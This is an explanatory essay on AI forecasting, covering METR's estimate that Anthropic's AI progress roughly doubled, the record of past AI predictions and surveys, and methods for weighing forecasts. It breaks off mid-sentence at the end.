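The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute,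 staffing and the use of AI.

Their main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. They compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| AECI growth, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
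| The same estimate under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making about two years of progress in one. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment that also allows for evidence and doubts the index doesn't capture.

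METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This makes the result more surprising, because the other inputs must have sped up much more than overall progress did. Suppose Anthropic's progress used to depend on compute and algorithms in the proportions that Genewein and colleagues give. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Their efficiency would have had to grow about 26-fold each year instead of threefold. This is possible, but it is a reason to suspect that the index has risen faster than general ability.

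METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration today, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so using AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace were instead 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, this factor would be about 1.2 or 2.1.

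People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance, and METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Anthropic therefore seems to be mostly at the stages of assistance and delegation. METR's result doesn't show what would happen under full automation.

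METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. That counts against the strongest version of the objection about experiments, at least at Anthropic for that year. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic's hardware is also still growing, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips.

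The true acceleration could be higher than METR's estimate if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if further automation is already speeding up progress. It could be lower if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where training is easiest.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially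 sensitive and could help others to speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. According to Zvi, METR staff hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Still, one team's reading of secret evidence deserves less confidence than a result that independent researchers can reproduce.

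### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A doubled pace of research doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this process in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (July 2026), a METR research note on how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

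The formula for r shows why a single boost would fade. Suppose cumulative research input doubles every year, and new AI tools then make everyone twice as productive but never improve again. Software progress would run at twice its old rate at first, 1.33 times after one year and 1.14 times after two, because each further doubling starts from a larger stock of past research. Progress would stay at twice the old rate only if AI's contribution kept growing.

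So how long the acceleration lasts is better evidence of strong feedback than how large it is. METR's period of fast growth covers only about a year, and AI was probably not the main cause at the start. If Anthropic's pace is still twice the old one at the end of 2027, without faster growth in computing power or staff, the speedup will be much harder to explain as a one-off gain.

The forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) fitted METR's AECI data quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A company can make a jump by training a much larger model, but it may not be able to repeat that every year. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than the headline figure.

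### Why public and internal figures disagree

Anthropic's own statements were more cautious than METR's. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

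METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

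In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Zvi says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report for that month's model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These findings disagree less than they seem to, because a true value of about 1.8 is compatible with "not yet 2", "at least 1.5" and "1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8".

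Public scores include only released models, so they may not reflect an acceleration inside a company. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If a company starts holding models back for longer, public scores will show slower progress than its internal results.

The estimate also depends on which companies are included. Suppose the best score in the industry rises 14 points every year, and a developer that starts six points behind catches up in one year. Its score rises 20 points, about 1.4 times as fast as the industry's best, even though the industry's pace hasn't changed. A similar catch-up may help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks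 less than its competitors do.

The choice of tests could also matter. If Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding than Epoch AI's, and AI had improved fastest at coding, Anthropic's index would rise faster. METR and Epoch AI also measure acceleration from different starting points. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024. METR found a later speed-up of almost the same size, measured against a baseline period that falls nearly all after April 2024.

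The writer Ramez Naam asks in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) why such feedback isn't visible in public data. On his reading, OpenAI's models have made little progress on tasks taken from the company's real research. This is some evidence against a general acceleration, but it doesn't contradict METR, whose conclusion covers well-specified tasks at a different company. Naam and METR would both be right if AI were getting better at carrying out experiments much faster than at deciding which ones to run, in which case the feedback loop would still depend on human researchers.

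Public scores should eventually show who is right, because Anthropic will probably release models as good as its current internal ones. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 174 in November 2026. By November 2027, it would reach 188 at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, or about 201 if the whole frontier moved 1.9 times as fast.

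## How past AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters have misjudged the pace of AI progress in both directions. The famous predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic about timing, and so were many promises about self-driving cars. Since 2022, organised panels have mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, but they were right that a computer could master chess, a single task with exact rules. In 1965 Simon made a much broader forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty years later, they still can't. That forecast covered work as varied as plumbing and diplomacy, and early programs' success at proving logic theorems was very little evidence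 about most of it.

Predictions of how quickly self-driving cars would spread were often too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast that driverless taxis would be possible somewhere by 2020 would have been right. Good demonstrations also misled people about safety. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone may still be much more dangerous than a human driver.

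Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for what separates good AI predictions from bad ones in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed looked much like the current ones. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was to be expected. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, get quick feedback, and can break a problem into parts. Someone predicting human-level AI gets no such feedback, because it will arrive at most once.

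The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, so the paper gives no reason to ignore experts.

### The 2022 tournament

Simon and Musk gave no probabilities, so nobody can check how well calibrated they were, but this can be checked for the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams to discuss questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

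The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four most discussed AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
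| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were unrelated, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that affected all four questions, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate surprises.

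On the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

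The same participants who expected too little of software were too optimistic about equipment that somebody had to pay for and build. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured about 10,000.

### What AI researchers expected

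AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The forecasts in the first survey were fairly accurate on narrow tasks. By Levermore's (2023) count, respondents had expected AI to reach nine of the survey's milestones by early 2023, and it had publicly reached ten. But he calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their median forecasts, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

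The timing of those forecasts looks better than the score suggests. Levermore also recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every development to take 1.5 times as long, and it worsened to 0.26. When he made every development come sooner by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. The researchers were therefore unsure about individual tasks but not obviously too early or too late overall. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk essay on the surveys, found only one task whose outcome fell outside the researchers' 90 per cent interval. They had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then. The writer said he would have been in awe of the researchers if he hadn't seen the 2022 survey.

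In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the estimated wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so the direction alone proves little, but the total shift of 19 years suggests that researchers gave too little weight to fast progress in the early surveys.

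The largest known miss is in mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by around 2050. In December 2024 the median forecast was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years later.

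People still dispute how much of that proof to credit to AI alone. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied that it had any access to their work. Even if Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's model still had to complete the proof, so a median forecast of 2054 now looks much too late.

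Researchers' answers about mathematics were also hard to reconcile with their answers about AI in general. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a famous open problem until 2054. People sometimes solve such problems, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task would probably solve one fairly soon, although a machine could be better than all mathematicians and still find them too hard. Each respondent to the 2023 survey got questions about only four of 39 specific tasks, so most people who gave a date for all tasks didn't give one for open problems. If the 2024 survey worked the same way, few respondents had any reason to notice the mismatch.

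The sample may help explain why these forecasts were late. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers to the 2024 survey and analysed 1,580 responses. It drew the names from academic venues where leading AI companies publish less and less, so the sample probably under-represented the people closest to the newest models. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are. In the 2023 survey's favour, its invitation was deliberately vague about the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, and Grace and colleagues found no sign that differences between those who answered and those who didn't had greatly affected the results.

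### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can move a survey's forecast by decades. The dates for all tasks and all occupations were more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, 69 years apart in 2023, and 56 years apart in 2024, so the gap isn't an accident of one sample.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated before estimating when all occupations would be. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, ahead of jobs in science and healthcare. It is too early to know whether they were right, but the choice is surprising given how quickly AI has since improved at programming and mathematics. They may have chosen these jobs because they understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs, such as nursing.

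The surveys also ask for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the year by which an event will have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The other half give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. (For the question about all tasks, the last period is 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.) In 2023, a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away according to people who gave years, and 34 years away according to people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, and the published date of 2047 falls between them.

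Survey forecasts of AI timelines are hard to analyse partly because some respondents never give a 50 per cent date. Suppose somebody thinks an event has a 4 per cent chance of happening within 10 years, 9 per cent within 20 and 20 per cent within 50. To estimate a 50 per cent date, an analyst has to fit a curve to those answers and extend it. An exponential curve that fits them well reaches 50 per cent after about 155 years, far beyond any period the respondent considered. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to make judgement calls both when they fit a curve to each response and when they combine the curves.

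Forecasts also depend on how a survey defines AI and whom it asks. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), the median forecast for AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person was 2040 to 2050, earlier than the 2061 in the 2016 survey. The earlier survey had an easier definition and included people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, so the later date doesn't show that experts became much more pessimistic.

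The careful forecasters in the 2022 tournament had the same trouble with wording. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their answers to a questionnaire after the tournament. Superforecasters gave a median 3.8 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, but a 3 per cent chance that it would before 2100. AI experts gave 15 per cent for 2070 and 5 per cent for 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so if the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

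The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. A date from one survey question is therefore better treated as a rough sign of opinion than as a measurement.

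### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared his forecasts and some of the other members' with what had happened.

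| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most members), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
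| Share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most members) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all. He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is one participant's account, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, but the other data mostly support his ranking. Superforecasters also gave the lowest probabilities to fast AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Portfolio reports that in 71 per cent of the current panel's forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts did.

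Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after the panel had made its forecasts, so the 94 per cent result may come from a somewhat different test. The forecasts were still too low, because models had passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early, before the correction.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read benchmark scores as if each percentage point were an equal step. If a model's score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, its odds of answering a question correctly have roughly doubled. If the odds keep doubling every year, the score reaches about 60 per cent after five more years. Someone expecting another two points each year would predict 14 per cent.

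*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted much faster progress than most panels did. It describes month by month how AI could take over AI research during 2027. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. A development that the scenario places 24 months away would take about 37 months at 65 per cent of the predicted pace and about 27 months at 90 per cent.

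That is only partly a miss, because the scenario shows what its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. If an event could happen in two years but might also take twenty, the most likely date comes well before the date by which it has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. A calibrated author should therefore expect events to run behind such a scenario more often than ahead of it. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

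The group's more recent computer model instead underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August 2026, even its fastest version, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic. They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

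This forecast is not cleanly settled. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true factor could be about 1.2, in which case the model may have been roughly right. Also, if a model gives each of twenty-five separate events a 4 per cent chance, about one of them should happen even if the model is right. Still, the acceleration was central to this model, and the forecasters responded to the miss by moving their forecasts for the automation of AI research into 2027.

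### Intervals that were too narrow

A forecaster can be wrong about a number and still be well calibrated if the interval is wide enough. Todd says that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals and that the other two were much too slow. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8 per cent of the time with 90 per cent intervals, or about 26 per cent of the time with 80 per cent intervals. Five forecasts are too few to judge his calibration well, and he counted two of the three successes before the date they concern, the end of 2026.

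The tournament is better evidence that forecasters' intervals are too narrow, because so many people gave low probabilities to the same kind of outcome. One likely cause is that forecasters allow for variation around the trend they expect but not for being wrong about the trend. Suppose ability doubles either once or twice a year, and nobody knows which. After two years it will be 4 or 16 times as high. A forecaster who predicts 8, give or take 2, will be wrong either way. An interval covering both possibilities would be better, even though it would look uselessly wide.

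### Which kinds of claim people forecast well

Recent forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and revenue but about right for the economy as a whole. Todd and most other panel members expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. That record is not very impressive, because a forecast of no change would have done equally well. It is also consistent with the underestimates of revenue. A hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so AI revenue could double several times before the increase was clear in total output.

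The forecasts that came too early mostly concerned whole jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, counts one success, a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, among five settled forecasts. The four failed forecasts were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, just as chess was only a small part of what Simon expected machines to do.

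Todd and the website seem to disagree about company leaders because they looked at different forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the prediction about code in March 2025, saying it might come true in three to six months. Fourteen months later, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. Todd suggests expecting six to eighteen months when a leader says six. That rule works fairly well here if Amodei's forecast was about Anthropic, but badly if it was about programmers everywhere.

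Such ambiguities make scoring partly a matter of judgement. When the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own AI forecasts, he found that he had predicted "impressive" progress without defining it and had left out details of how to measure results on Atari games. He asked experts in those areas to help him decide. Most people would skip such forecasts and score the ones with numbers, which are usually about benchmarks. Developers train models with benchmarks in mind, so a record made up mostly of benchmark forecasts probably exaggerates how much people have underestimated AI in general.

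Scoring long-range forecasts before their dates arrive creates another bias, because it mostly finds the ones that were too cautious. If somebody predicts that AI will solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054, that forecast can be settled in 2026 only if AI has already solved one. If AI takes longer than predicted, nobody will know until 2054. The olympiad result and the mathematics survey both have this problem, although forecasts on the tournament's benchmark questions, which had fixed dates, were also too low. Collecting bold predictions with short deadlines creates the opposite bias and turns up mostly hype, because those predictions fail quickly and publicly.

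Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the rest of the century much as everyone else did.

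## How to set confidence in forecasts about AI

The forecasts about AI that are still open give very different dates, partly because they concern different events and assume different conditions.

The AI Futures Project published one of the boldest forecasts on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

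Others have since changed their forecasts in the same direction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in an interview released on 16 November that superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year at the present pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

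The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
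| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano (November 2026) | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Present pace continues |
| Legg (November 2026) | AGI | 65% before 2028 | None reported |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | AI that passes a set of cognitive and robotics tests | Median October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey (December 2024) | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
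| Forecasting Research Institute panel (April–May 2026) | AGI, as Lee describes it | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by experts from many countries, gave no date. It said that different experts thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress was possible.

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median member gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 per cent (half of 80) than 50.

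### Why the dates differ

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions of AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's yearly review, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee objects that without a definition nobody will know how to score the prediction. In an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, but anyone who thinks AGI already exists must mean something weaker by it than the institute's panel does.

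The panel's date is eight years later than the AI Impacts survey's, and definitions can't easily explain the gap. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and the hardest tenth of tasks, and lets AI cost five times as much as a person. The survey requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. The panel's definition may be stricter only in comparing AI with a top-tenth professional. The panel also answered about 16 months later, after AI had beaten most forecasts, and its median excludes futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Nearly all of these differences should have made the panel's date earlier, so the two groups must be judging the evidence differently or reacting to how the questions were worded.

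Forecasters also had different evidence. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's update, and it came out after the Metaculus figure, the panel's answers and the survey. Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could finish at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. He thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks that a program can mark.

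Naam's evidence is worth taking seriously because it is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is. But it covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released such detailed figures. METR studied only Anthropic, so both findings could be correct if the companies are progressing at different rates.

Forecasters who share the same evidence still have to use judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the same milestone as the AI Futures Project, has read the same METR report, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". People can also agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it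 will take several decades. Erdil thinks high scores reveal less about how close human-level AI is than Lifland does.

### Four ways to reach a probability

One way to forecast is to extend a trend. This requires a measure, a growth rate and a threshold at which the event will have happened, and the threshold is often the weakest part. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the 80 per cent time horizon he assumed such an AI needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, from late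 2029 to mid-2028, so perhaps a third of the revision came from his impression of one model.

A causal model is meant to represent how computing power, researchers and automation affect one another. It can include feedback, which a straight-line extrapolation can't, but its builders have to guess many of the settings. In April 2025 Lifland's version of one such model gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to 2039. A revised version the next month gave 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052, according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The final views of the group's members depend on intuition as well as on the models' results, according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

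In November the group kept its newer model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate of AI's contribution. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Filtering the runs is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound. But the model had given a speed-up that large a very low probability, so only a small and unusual group of runs passed the filter, and those runs still contain any basic error in the model.

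A third method is to look at similar cases in the past, known as a reference class. One old rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, needs only the number of years of failure. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956. After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 12 per cent chance of it in the next ten. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, the chance is 40 per cent. Both start dates are defensible, but the rule ignores everything people know about present systems, so it is a decent first estimate only for someone who knows nothing else.

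The last method is to combine many people's forecasts. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. AI may soon make such forecasts much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", and many of the important questions about AI are of this kind.

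Agreement between methods is a reason for more confidence, but usually a weaker one than it seems. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends and got dates of July or September 2027 from growth in AI's research taste, late 2027 from the share of work that Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Much of this evidence comes from one company or from METR's study of it, so a single error could move several of the dates together. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They call these methods independent, which is too generous because the people behind all three watched the same AI models come out.

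### When experts disagree or have a stake

Different ways of combining the same forecasts can give answers that differ by about a factor of two. Suppose one expert gives an event a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 2 per cent. The average is 26 per cent. Another common rule multiplies the odds and takes the square root. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, so the result is 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent. The average suits a reader who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. The second rule gives more weight to near-certainty, which is risky when forecasters are often too sure of themselves.

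It is often better to find out what would change the experts' minds. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The two groups' estimates moved closer together, to medians of 20.5 and 18 per cent respectively, when they were told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for giving up the assumptions behind forecasts of a long wait, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

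A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has a stake in it, because they might have made it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks AGI within three years is 20 per cent likely, then hears a company's chief executive predict it. If the executive would say this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent when it was false, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the reader's probability should rise to only 27 per cent. Evidence that other people can check deserves much more weight. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction more precise and gave it about a 6 per cent chance.

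A forecaster with a stake may still be right, and the stake need not be financial. Christiano wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop some of the research that makes AI more capable, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. But someone who has spent years on AI safety may be quicker to believe that danger is close. Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause in the same post as their forecast. When forecasters have a stake of either kind, it makes sense to examine their reasoning closely and give little weight to the number alone.

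### The chance that all four claims are true

Suppose a forecaster has stated the four claims precisely and gives them these probabilities, chosen only for illustration: smarter 0.9, cheap 0.8, powerful 0.7 and fast 0.6. If the claims were independent, the chance that all four are true would be:

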